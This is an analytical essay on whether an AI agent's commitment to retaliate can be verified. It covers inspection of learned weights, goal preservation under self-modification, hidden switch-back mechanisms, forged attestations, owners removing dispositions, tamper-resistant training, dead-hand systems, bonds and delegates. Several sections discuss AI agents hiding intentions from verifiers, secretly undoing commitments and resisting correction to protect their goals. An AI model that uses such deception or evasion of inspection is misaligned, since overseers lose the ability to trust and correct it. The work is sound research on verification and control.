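Researchers disagree about how well much more capable AIs could inspect each other's learned policies. Leskelä expected learned systems to stay about as opaque to each other as human brains are. AIs trained separately might understand each other even less than people do, because they lack a shared evolutionary history. Other researchers expect an advanced AI to succeed more or less by default, since examining a large network may be easier than hiding an intention in it.

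The worm *C. elegans* illustrates the disagreement. Biologists have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons but still can't explain most of what its nervous system does, even though their own brains have tens of billions of neurons. Pessimists take this to show that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee understanding. Optimists reply that the map doesn't include the strength of each connection, whereas a verifier with the claimant's weights knows every strength exactly and can run the network as often as it likes.

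The recent experiments give each side some support. Probes for sabotage worked well on more capable models, and the attempt to evade activation matching failed. But in AuditBench, white-box tools did worse on average than conversation alone on models given the stricter training against confession. That training didn't target the white-box tools, whereas a pretender could train against them directly.

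The verifier's chances may depend heavily on whether the claimant must hand over its weights before it knows how they will be examined. If so, the claimant can't prepare for a method the verifier has kept secret. It can still prepare for every published method, though, and only one exception to its retaliatory policy has to go undetected. A stronger verifier also has a better chance of finding what a weaker claimant has hidden, and an agent that needs deterrence may be weaker than its potential attacker. If the claimant is more capable, the verifier should put little weight on having found nothing.

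## Checking that the disposition cannot be undone later

An inspection gives the verifier evidence about the claimant's current disposition, but the verifier needs to know how the claimant will respond to a later attack. Before then, the claimant might remove the disposition itself, a mechanism it planted before the change might remove it without its consent, or an outsider such as its owner or developer might remove it. Evidence against one of these possibilities may not count against the others. For example, a claimant that sincerely values revenge might keep the disposition if left alone, but an owner who doesn't value revenge could still remove it.

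### Whether the claimant would change itself back

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the usual reason to think an agent wouldn't undo the disposition. A rational agent that wants only to make paperclips will, by default, want to stop anyone from tampering with that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain why in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. If the agent considers switching to thumbtacks, it can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep the old one.

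The argument is weaker for revenge than for paperclips. Suppose the claimant has given itself a revenge term worth 6. By its new goals, retaliating after an attack is worth −25 + 6 = −19, and absorbing the attack is worth −20. If it removes the term openly, the verifier attacks, and the claimant gets −20 instead of 0. If it removes the term secretly, the verifier is still deterred, so the claimant loses only 1, and only if an attack comes anyway. With a 5% chance of attack, the average loss is 0.05. Almost any inconvenience of keeping the term could outweigh that, even the storage space it takes up, which Omohundro listed as a possible reason for an agent to alter its goals.

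A larger term gives the claimant more reason to keep it, but if the reward for revenge exceeds 25, the claimant prefers an attack followed by retaliation to peace. A penalty for leaving an attack unanswered avoids this problem. With a penalty of 100, the claimant values absorbing an attack at −120 and retaliating at −25. If it secretly removed the penalty and then absorbed an attack, it would be 95 worse off by its current values.

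Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the general argument into a theorem and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. The agents they call *realistic* value a change to themselves as

expected sum of γ^k × u(what the changed agent brings about at step k),

where u is the agent's current measure of success and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later steps. A *hedonistic* agent uses the measure that it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current measure but doesn't foresee that a change will affect its later actions.

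| Design | What it does with a goal of revenge |
|---|---|
| Realistic | Keeps it |
| Hedonistic | Swaps it for a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | May drop it by accident |

In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that sets its own measure of success to the maximum whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent uses the command, but a realistic one doesn't, because it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win.

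Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, such as ones that save computing time. The proof covers the response to an attack because it assumes that the agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring. Without that assumption, a claimant certain that deterrence would work could delete the disposition and expect to lose nothing. The proof also doesn't rule out an agent interfering with what it observes. A claimant whose goals reward it for receiving a report that its strike has landed could keep those goals forever and forge the report.

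*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unpainted, but by then she no longer wants it blue. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is necessary to achieve it.

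The critic's reply is convincing for an agent that judges the future by its current goals, which is how Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent. But a given claimant may not work this way. Rhyss accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and doesn't predict that AI agents will drop theirs. The paper therefore gives a verifier no particular reason to expect reversion, but it is a warning against ruling reversion out just because the claimant is intelligent.

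*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes, in discussing self-preservation, that an agent may have many final goals, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing how it balances them when they conflict. A revenge term conflicts with the claimant's other goals whenever retaliating would set those goals back. With a learned policy, the verifier can let a copy edit itself and check whether the revenge term survives, running the test both before and after a staged attack.

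### Pressure after an attack

After an attack, a realistic agent may delete its revenge term because it judges the deletion by its current goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that receives an order to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser obeys because it works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing. Miller and colleagues describe a similar case in which a villain with a gun and a device for reading goals threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its goals.

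A verifier could make the same demand. Suppose it attacks, then threatens to attack again and take another 20 unless the claimant deletes its revenge term. If the claimant believes this, retaliating is worth −25 + 6 − 20 = −39, while deleting the term and absorbing the first attack is worth −20. So it deletes the term, and the verifier can attack again later without facing retaliation. With the penalty of 100, retaliating is worth −45 and deleting is worth −120, so the claimant refuses. The second attack would have to take more than 95 before the claimant would delete the term.

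The same demand is much weaker before any attack, because the verifier would have to carry out its threat against a claimant that still retaliates, and would lose 40.

If the claimant has installed only a rule and kept its old goals, those goals give it a reason to remove the rule. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to agents whose behaviour is already the best available by their own goals. It doesn't apply here, because the rule makes the claimant lose 5 after an attack. If the claimant can edit the rule, it will want to delete it after an attack, when the rule should take effect.

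Everitt and colleagues describe a way to turn any rule into a goal by giving the agent the highest possible score whenever its latest action is the one the rule prescribes. An agent with this goal would protect the rule but care about nothing else. If the claimant also has other goals, the verifier again has to find out how much weight the claimant gives to obeying the rule compared with those goals.

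### Loyalty to earlier goals

Miller and colleagues show how a series of voluntary changes can end badly for the agent that makes them. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes itself to value both products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so both agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

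To prevent this, Miller and colleagues propose that whenever an agent changes its goals, it should add a heavy penalty for any later change that would leave it worse off as judged by its earlier goals. A claimant that followed this advice when installing a revenge term would protect the term only some of the time.

| When the claimant removes the term | Effect by its original goals | Does the penalty apply? |
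|---|---|---|
| Openly, before an attack | Falls from 0 to −20 | Yes |
| Secretly, before an attack | No loss | No |
| After an attack, before retaliating | Rises from −25 to −20 | No |

So the penalty preserves the deterrent but not the retaliation. A verifier that found this penalty in the claimant's code should lower its estimate that the claimant would strike back. Miller and colleagues recognise the general problem that other agents will trust an agent less if its past goals make its current ones easier to change. For example, a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust a former paperclip maximiser that now values thumbtacks, because the next change could erase that value.

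The verifier would be more convinced if the claimant penalised removal of the revenge term even when its original goals favoured removal. The claimant's earlier self has a reason to omit this penalty, because it wants its future self to keep serving the original goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that the earlier self might even limit its future self's desire to add such restrictions.

Concern for its reputation may not stop the claimant from undoing the disposition either. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent known to be able to rewrite itself loses less by breaking its word, because it can make a new visible change to regain other agents' trust.

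### Mechanisms planted before the change

Before installing the disposition, the claimant could set up a way to reverse it that doesn't depend on its changed self. Miller and colleagues describe a *switch-back mechanism*, such as a computer virus hidden near the agent's code that restores the old goals after some time.

In their story, an agent that has come to care about people realises that it may have planted such a mechanism. It doesn't remember doing so, but its earlier self could have falsified its memories. It uses considerable computing power to search for the mechanism and briefly considers destroying itself to be safe, but decides that the risk is too small to justify that.

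Miller and colleagues predict that many kinds of agent would take precautions like these. How hard a claimant would search for reversion mechanisms depends on what it has to lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one exists. If the verifier would find out about the reversion and attack, a claimant with a revenge term worth 6 loses 20, so a perfect search is worth 2 to it. If the reversion would stay secret, the claimant loses only 1, and only if it is attacked. With a 5% chance of attack, the search is worth 0.005. A claimant may therefore barely look for mechanisms that would work secretly, which are the ones a verifier most needs it to find.

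After the change, the claimant may also be sincerely wrong about itself. It can tell the verifier that it has no mechanism for undoing the disposition, and a probe of its activations may confirm that it believes this. But neither the statement nor the probe result would be evidence about a mechanism that its earlier self hid from it.

The verifier can search as well, with help from the claimant if the change is genuine. It can run a copy of the claimant with the clock set forward by a year, which may set off a hidden timer. It can also ask the claimant to move to a newly installed machine, taking only files the verifier has inspected. This leaves behind a virus elsewhere on the old machine, but not one hidden in the weights. A mechanism outside the computer would survive both measures. For example, the claimant's earlier self might have paid a contractor to restore a backup in six months.

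### Owners, successors and copies

Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, not changes made by its creator. They also point out that if designers specify the wrong goals, an agent that protects its goals will resist correction. An owner has an especially good reason to keep control over an agent that might start a conflict after a false alarm. Without evidence to the contrary, the verifier should assume that the owner can undo the disposition.

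The owner doesn't always have to alter the program that the verifier inspected.

| What the owner does | What happens to the inspected program |
|---|---|
| Installs an update | A new version replaces it |
| Trains the model further | Its weights change |
| Restores a backup from before the change | The old agent replaces it |
| Appoints a successor | It stays intact but loses control of the weapon |
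| Keeps an unmodified copy elsewhere | It stays intact, but the copy may work against it |

An owner with the right to install updates can remove the disposition at any time, and may do so by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safety training of language models. Training a claimant for a new task could similarly weaken its disposition to retaliate without the owner or the claimant noticing.

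Attestation can reveal the first three changes in the table, because each alters the files that the hardware measures. It can't reveal a successor or a second copy if the verifier checks only the original program. The owner could retire the claimant with its retaliatory disposition intact, and no retaliation would follow an attack. Letting only the inspected program fire the weapon doesn't solve this, because a peaceful successor would never need to fire it. The verifier needs evidence that the owner cannot disconnect the claimant from the weapon.

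An unmodified copy could also control the claimant's money or instruct the people who maintain its machines. The verifier would have to account for every copy with such powers, including any offline copy that would start only after an attack.

### Proving that something is gone

The claimant might offer to delete every copy of its earlier self, but the verifier can't tell from watching a file being deleted whether other copies exist. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what agents could gain by proving that they had forgotten something. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and suggest that AI agents could do the same by handling information inside trusted execution environments that later delete it. They acknowledge that without such an environment, an agent could keep hidden copies.

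Trusted hardware can help prove deletion only if the deleted information never left it. A claimant that ran on ordinary computers before it changed itself can't prove that nobody copied it then. To prove that, it would need to have run inside the protected hardware from the start, under software that never let anyone export it. Schlegel and Sun's formal model doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the other players can see an agent take the pill. A claimant that can forge attestations could also forge the evidence of deletion.

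Deletion is easier to prove for a secret that exists only briefly. Schlegel and Sun describe *one-time programs*, which run exactly once and then delete their secrets. A claimant could use one to create a digital key for approving updates, sign its final version with that key, and then destroy the key. The verifier could inspect the program in advance to confirm that it never releases the key.

### What technical barriers prove

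Destroying the update key is one of several barriers to later changes. Each supports only a narrow conclusion.

| Barrier | What it can prove | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed update key | Nobody can install a new version through the normal route | A hidden copy of the key, or a different machine |
| Read-only or hard-wired weights | The weights on this chip cannot change | Changes to the software around them, or a different chip |
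| Rollback protection | This machine will not load an older version | An old program with a new version number |
| Training that resists fine-tuning | Some attempts to retrain the model will fail | A stronger attempt, or different weights |

Without an update key, nobody can repair the claimant either. If researchers later discover a security flaw in its software, the flaw stays, and an attacker may be able to use it to disable the claimant. A mistake in the definition of an attack would also be permanent.

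Manufacturers can store a model's weights in memory that nobody can rewrite, or build them into the wiring of a chip. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its stored memories and the code that acts on its outputs. Someone who can alter the activations while the model runs can also change what it does without changing the weights, as Sun and Zhang did when they made a model more generous. The verifier has to know that the surrounding software is fixed too.

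Rollback protection usually relies on a hardware counter that can only go up. The machine won't run any program with a version number below the counter, which stops the owner from restoring an ordinary backup. But an owner that still has the update key can give the old agent a higher number and sign it again. The counter is much more useful if the owner has also destroyed the key.

The best evidence on training that resists fine-tuning comes from efforts to protect models against misuse. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and scored their compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. After tampering, every model's highest score was above 0.74, while its general ability had fallen by no more than 10%. Most of the tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

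Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences, and none withstood full-strength tampering. One carefully tuned defence lowered a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attempt, but every configuration in the same comparison scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength version. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of such defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers had confirmed only several hundred. A verifier should give little weight to resistance that only the claimant's developer has measured.

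*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data with dangerous material removed appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier work had tested. This is unlikely to help a claimant, because a model needs a lot of training to learn a difficult subject from scratch but no special knowledge to do nothing after an attack.

None of these studies tested retaliation, and relying on them may make a claimant's disposition look harder to undo than it is. Hossain and colleagues counted tampering as successful only if the model kept most of its abilities, but an owner who wants to call off a strike doesn't need the model to keep them. Some researchers have designed models to lose their abilities when someone trains them for harmful purposes. That helps against misuse but wouldn't help here, because a broken model doesn't retaliate either.

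### The time between the check and the attack

Suppose that, despite these barriers, the disposition has a 1% chance of reverting each month. The chance that it survives n months is 0.99^n.

| Months since the check | Chance that the disposition survives |
|---|---|
| 6 | 94% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 24 | 79% |
| 60 | 55% |

Whether this decline matters depends on the verifier's threshold. With the earlier table's figures for the other three conditions, the probability of retaliation stays above 0.2 for almost ten years. But if the verifier has a threshold of 0.8 and is 95% sure of each of those three conditions, a single check is enough for only six months, because the probability falls just below 0.8 by the seventh.

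Assuming a constant reversion rate can be too pessimistic if claimants differ. Suppose 80% of claimants never revert and the other 20% have a 5% chance of doing so each month. The average rate starts at 1% but falls as the unreliable claimants drop out, so 86% of dispositions survive 24 months, instead of the 79% expected at a constant 1%. The assumption can be too optimistic if reversion is on a timer. If most planted mechanisms trigger after a year, a claimant might look reliable for 11 months and then revert.

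Repeated attestation can stop the verifier's confidence from declining, but only to the extent that it reveals reversions. Suppose again that the reversion rate is 1% a month, the verifier checks every month, and any reversion missed by one check is missed by all later ones.

| Share of reversions that attestation reveals | Confidence after 24 monthly passes |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Half | 88% |
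| 90% | 97% |
| All | 100% |

If the claimant can forge its reports, it belongs in the top row, and the verifier learns no more from 24 passes than from the original inspection. The same is true if reversion is likely only through a successor that the attestation doesn't cover. Checking more often doesn't help in either case, so the verifier would do better to check more things, such as who controls the weapon.

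The verifier also needs a policy for missed reports. Suppose that 2% of intact claimants miss a report each month because of ordinary faults, and that a claimant always stops reporting when it reverts. After one missed report, the chance that the disposition is intact is about 66%. A verifier with a threshold of 0.2 should still hold back, but one with a threshold of 0.8 might attack when the only fault is a broken cable. To deter the second verifier, a claimant needs a backup connection.

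Full inspections are harder to repeat than attestation, because each one may reveal weaknesses that help an attacker. Schlegel and Sun suggest a remedy in a story about two countries on the brink of war. Each sends a general to examine the other's weapons and negotiate, and the general then forgets the details. A verifier could similarly send an AI inspector that runs on trusted hardware, reports only whether the claimant passed, and deletes everything else. The claimant would have to verify that the inspector deletes this information.

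Repeated checks cannot stop an agent from changing its disposition in the minutes after an attack, when it is most tempted to cancel the retaliation. Continuous attestation would reveal such a change, but only after the verifier had already attacked.

A compulsory delay on changes would deal with this better than more frequent checks. Suppose the hardware accepts changes to the claimant's program only after displaying them publicly for 30 days, and the program retaliates within 60 seconds of confirming an attack. A change submitted after the attack would then take effect too late to prevent retaliation. If the verifier checks every week and finds no change pending, it knows at any point until the next check that the program will stay the same for at least another 23 days. The owner can still correct a faulty trigger, which would be impossible if it had destroyed the update key.

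A delay protects a fixed rule better than it protects a preference, because a claimant that weighs costs and benefits can accept a settlement without changing its program. A delay also doesn't stop the owner from cutting the power, so the verifier still has to check whether anyone can reach the switch within those 60 seconds.

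## Commitments built to be checked

A sincere claimant might make itself easier to check by adding a compulsory delay on changes. It could go further and move the commitment out of its own mind, into a small machine, a financial contract or a separate agent. Leskelä surveyed such mechanisms for AI systems, looking for ones that can express many kinds of commitment, work for agents of any design and use few enough resources to be worthwhile. Being able to express many kinds of commitment matters less for retaliation than for trade, because the claimant needs only one commitment, with one trigger and one response.

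### Simple automatic devices

A small device is easier to verify than a mind because the verifier can test everything it does. Suppose a device has ten inputs, each on or off, and 16 possible internal states. That makes 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 cases, which the verifier could go through in under five hours at one test a second. The verifier would also have to open the device to check for extra memory or a hidden receiver. These checks are practical for a device with a few dozen components, but not for a model with billions of weights.

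A simple retaliatory device can be easy to check, but it lacks judgement. For example, a power cut would set off a device that strikes when a data centre stops sending a signal. Leskelä doubts that a mechanism simple enough to verify could capture the commitment an agent would ideally make in a complex situation.

Adding sensors helps only up to a point. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, detects 90% of real attacks, and errs independently of the others.

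| When the device strikes | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% | 90% |
| Two sensors both report one | 0.01% | 81% |
| Either of two sensors reports one | About 2% | 99% |

If both sensors must agree, an attacker needs to block only one to prevent retaliation, but if either is enough, anyone who wants to start a war needs to fool only one.

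In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the similar problem of how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their options is an *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. They note that jamming a signal is often easier than forging an authenticated one, but that with physical sensors, such as seismic ones, it may be easier to fake an attack than to hide one completely. Each side also has a reason to argue for trigger conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. Narrow conditions are safer in this respect. A weapon that works only inside a certain area has to determine its location, which is much simpler than determining whether someone has committed aggression.

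### What outsiders knew about Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a device proves little if its owner keeps it secret. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes Perimeter as one of several channels for delivering a launch order. After detecting a missile attack, the leadership could send a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. If command posts then lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue the order themselves. Perimeter's command missiles would fly over the country transmitting the order, and surviving missiles in silos would launch without action by their crews.

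On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in a rehearsal it mistook for an ordinary test. Almost nine years later, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained that the first missile had relayed a launch order and the second had fired in response. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, also seems to have been surprised by the system. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, when a journalist described it to him, he said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

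Former insiders disagree about whether a person has to make the final decision. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed several of them for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command missiles without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he had designed the automatic trigger with his staff, told Hines and colleagues that the head of the armed forces had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized".

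Far more physical evidence has not settled whether an officer or a circuit sends the order in Russia's nuclear retaliation system. In September 2026, three news organisations reported on a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) notes that the investigators reviewed about 2.5 million documents and calculated that the project had used some 20,000 tons of steel. These records show that Russia built a very large bunker, but not how the order is sent. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the system, wrote that it can operate either way. Podvig replies that this capability already existed in the 1980s, and that a Soviet document shows the military was not using the automatic mode then.

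The document also contains a proposal that would have made the system more useful as a deterrent. When nuclear war seemed imminent, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic mode and officially notified the adversary (Khodorkovsky, 2026, *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*). The Soviet Union did not adopt the plan, and even if it had, the Americans would have had no way to check that the system was in automatic mode.

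Podvig doubts that the choice of mode matters much at the command post, since an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does the same job as a circuit. But officers don't always follow procedure. The missile forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. The same independence could prevent retaliation after a real attack. If a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a nuclear attacker, an officer who turns the key only half the time will still deter it. But an attacker deterred only by a chance of at least 80% would need to know which mode was in use.

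The secrecy may not have been a blunder if deterring the Americans wasn't the main purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a magazine article in which two people who knew the system say it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If retaliation was guaranteed, those leaders had less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning. A claimant could gain this benefit from a secret device, but it would still have to reveal the device to deter anyone else.

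### Bonds and smart contracts

The claimant can deposit a bond instead of building a device, and lose the bond if someone attacks it and it doesn't retaliate. In the example game, absorbing an attack leaves the claimant at −20 and retaliating leaves it at −25, so any bond above 5 makes retaliation the better choice. The verifier doesn't have to find out whether the claimant has changed its goals, because a claimant with unchanged goals would retaliate too, provided it can strike and cares about the money.

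Like a small revenge term, a bond B only slightly above 5 leaves room for a settlement after the attack. The claimant is B − 5 better off retaliating than holding back, so it won't settle for less than B − 5. If the bond is at least 15, the verifier would have to pay at least 10 to settle, which is all it gains from the attack, so attacking and then settling is unprofitable.

The verifier also has to check where a lost bond goes. If it goes to a secret partner who will hand it back, the claimant loses nothing. If it goes to the verifier, the verifier has more reason to attack. Destroying the money avoids both problems, but the claimant may still have a private agreement with someone who will compensate it for the loss.

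A *smart contract* can hold the bond and enforce the terms. It is a program that moves money when its conditions are met, and it runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read a published contract, and no single operator can switch it off. If its code allows no changes, neither side can alter the terms after an attack.

Smart contracts are best suited to financial retaliation, because both the offence and the response can be recorded in the ledger. Suppose two trading agents each deposit 40, and one of them could gain 10 by failing to make a payment. If the ledger shows no payment by the deadline, the contract can automatically destroy the defaulter's deposit, and nobody can stop it. However, both agents have to deposit the money beforehand. An agent may do that to gain a trading partner, but it has little reason to do it for someone who merely threatens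 it.

A physical attack leaves no entry in the ledger, so the contract would need an *oracle*, an outside service that reports events to it. The verifier would have to trust that service. An attacker could bribe or deceive the oracle into reporting that nothing had happened. The claimant could bribe it to report retaliation that never took place, and so recover its bond.

A human institution could instead hold the bond in escrow. Patell and Guest consider this for a promise not to attack, and find that a state could wait until it had its assets back and then break the promise. They suggest assets that can stay in escrow indefinitely, such as AI chips housed in a foreign country, which their owner could still use remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke the promise. A claimant could also offer chips, but its host would have to punish it for *not* striking back,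 and a host that wanted to prevent a wider war might choose not to.

Patell and Guest also warn that a powerful state might take its assets back by force. When a bond backs a threat of retaliation, the verifier, as the potential attacker, might also interfere with it. If the verifier can seize or destroy the bond at the start of its attack, the claimant has nothing left to lose by holding back.

### Delegates with different goals

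The claimant could also hand the decision to an agent that wants to retaliate. The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied such delegation in 1987. In Leskelä's example of their idea, a company makes a manager responsible for keeping it in the market, regardless of profit. If a rival enters, an owner who cared about profit might give way to avoid a price war, but the manager will fight. A rival that knows this may stay out, so the owner can earn more by hiring someone who doesn't try to maximise profit.

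In the example game, the claimant loses 5 by retaliating, but a delegate whose only goal is to punish attackers loses nothing. Retaliation is then the delegate's best choice even after the attack, so the threat now passes the test of subgame perfection.

The verifier still has to confirm that the delegate has those goals. The claimant could announce a vengeful delegate but appoint a mild one, or secretly promise the delegate a reward for holding back. Leskelä, citing Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, points out that delegation works only if the delegate's altered incentives are already credible. If the delegate is as complex as the claimant, its goals may be just as hard to verify.

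Delegation makes checking easier if the delegate is simpler than the claimant or if the verifier can watch its training. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single bargaining situation, with the details open to observers. But she doubts that bargaining can be separated from enforcing the result, and enforcement would probably take a more capable agent. That objection is weaker for retaliation, because one strike can be much simpler than years of enforcing an agreement. The delegate must still be capable enough to recognise an attack, and the claimant must be unable to dismiss the delegate once the attack has begun.

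### Building an agent together

In Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, the proposal is for two AIs that want to cooperate to build a third one together. The new agent would maximise a weighted average of their goals,

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ measure what the two original agents want and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The two agents first agree on a design. They build the new agent where both can watch, check that it matches the design, and hand over all their information and assets. To protect themselves against a partner that backs out, they could design it to serve only the first agent if the second hands over nothing, and the reverse.

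Dai argues that this is much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. Neither side has to judge the other's sincerity or read its old code, because the old agents no longer control anything. An override clause in an old agent's code matters only if someone copies it into the new agent, whose code both sides can inspect from the first line.

The two agents have to establish that neither has kept a hidden copy of itself with enough computing power to act later. Proving that a country has no secret AI systems poses the same difficulty, and Patell and Guest think it might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

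To deter an attack, the claimant and the verifier could jointly build a guardian that strikes the verifier if the verifier attacks. But the verifier has little reason to help, since it would give up its chance to gain 10 by attacking. The claimant could instead build the guardian with other potential victims, but they want the threat believed as much as the claimant does, so the verifier should give their assurances little weight.

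The verifier's incentives change if each side can attack the other. Suppose a side gains 10 by attacking and loses 20 if attacked. Without retaliation, each side is better off attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and both end at −10. A guardian that punishes whichever side attacks first would leave both at 0, so both have a reason to build it and check it carefully. Joint construction therefore suits mutual deterrence much better than it suits a threat that protects only one side.

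### Inspectors that keep secrets

An inspector that reports only a pass or a fail could be a neutral arbitrator instead of the verifier's own agent. Leskelä imagines a group of AI agents building such an arbitrator together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. It would have no other goals and far more computing power than any of them, because it might have to understand minds too messy for them to understand, and it would have to keep growing as they did. The agents would run it only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than the resources it used, and Leskelä isn't sure they would be.

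Passing trust along a chain takes fewer resources. If A understands B because they share many components, and B has a long history with C, then B can vouch for A and C to each other. The assurance weakens with every link. If each link is 90% reliable and the errors are independent, a chain of two links is 81% reliable. Dai notes that if agents keep combining into larger groups, the last two groups will have no third party to trust.

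Limited reporting matters because a full inspection can expose secrets unrelated to the claim. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain 4 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 6 from an attack on the wrong one. If both places are equally likely, attacking loses 1 on average, so country 1 doesn't try. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also learn where the weak point is, and country 1 could then attack it and gain 4. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse inspection, and the two may fight a war that proof of its strength could have prevented.

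DiGiovanni and Clifton propose *conditional disclosure*, in which each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program also reveals its own and is committed to the agreed behaviour. Country 2 can then disclose everything if country 1 has bound itself not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse.

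The programs could easily get stuck, with each waiting to see whether the other will disclose. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without waiting, and a shared random signal makes them do so together. This leaves a small opening for cheats, whose average gain is at most

u × ((1 − ε)^−2 − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, the limit is about 2% of u.

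The theorem assumes that programs really control what the players do, which is much of what someone verifying a retaliation claim wants to establish. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that demonstrating this is an obstacle. Conditional disclosure therefore can't replace attestation, but it can make an honest claimant more willing to allow an inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a way to disclose less. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside. The copies report only what the programs decide, and if a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The agents don't need to trust a mediator, but both must trust the box, which probably requires trusted hardware.

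Yes-or-no answers, like test attacks on a copy, can expose a weakness if the verifier may ask enough questions. Suppose the claimant retaliates against all but one of 1,000 kinds of attack. If the verifier can use the box to check whether the claimant retaliates against every attack on a given list, it can keep halving the list and find the gap in ten questions. The claimant should agree to only one question, about the whole list, and fix any gap before the inspection.

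### Costly signals and removed options

A claimant can prove its sincerity by giving up something valuable only if what it gives up affects its choice after an attack. Suppose it destroys 10 of its resources, and installing the disposition uses another 2. If the verifier believes the claim, a genuine claimant finishes at −12 and a pretender at −10. Both are better off than at −20, so the pretender will make the same sacrifice. It could even give up more than a genuine claimant and still benefit, because it hasn't used any resources on installation.

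Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about promises of restraint. An aggressive state gains at least as much from being believed as a restrained one does, so it will match any cost that doesn't depend on its later conduct. They distinguish four kinds of cost, which apply to retaliation as follows.

| Kind of cost | When the claimant bears it | Does it encourage retaliation after an attack? |
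|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Yes |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets some back by keeping its word | Yes |

In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands works when the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Even an aggressive state then keeps its word, so its rivals don't need to know which kind of state they face. But few penalties could match that gain if it is lasting dominance over every other country. A claimant gains only 5 by failing to retaliate, so a much smaller penalty may be enough. The penalty must still matter after the attack, though, and a claimant that expects to be destroyed either way may not care about losing a deposit.

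Removing an option altogether, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, avoids having to set the right penalty for choosing it. An agent that commits to restraint this way must make itself unable to attack, so rivals have to rule out every hidden system that could carry out an attack. An agent that commits to retaliation must make itself unable to hold back. A second, hidden weapon doesn't undermine that commitment, since it only gives the agent another way to strike. The verifier needs to find one working system and then establish that nothing can stop it, which includes ruling out a hidden off switch.

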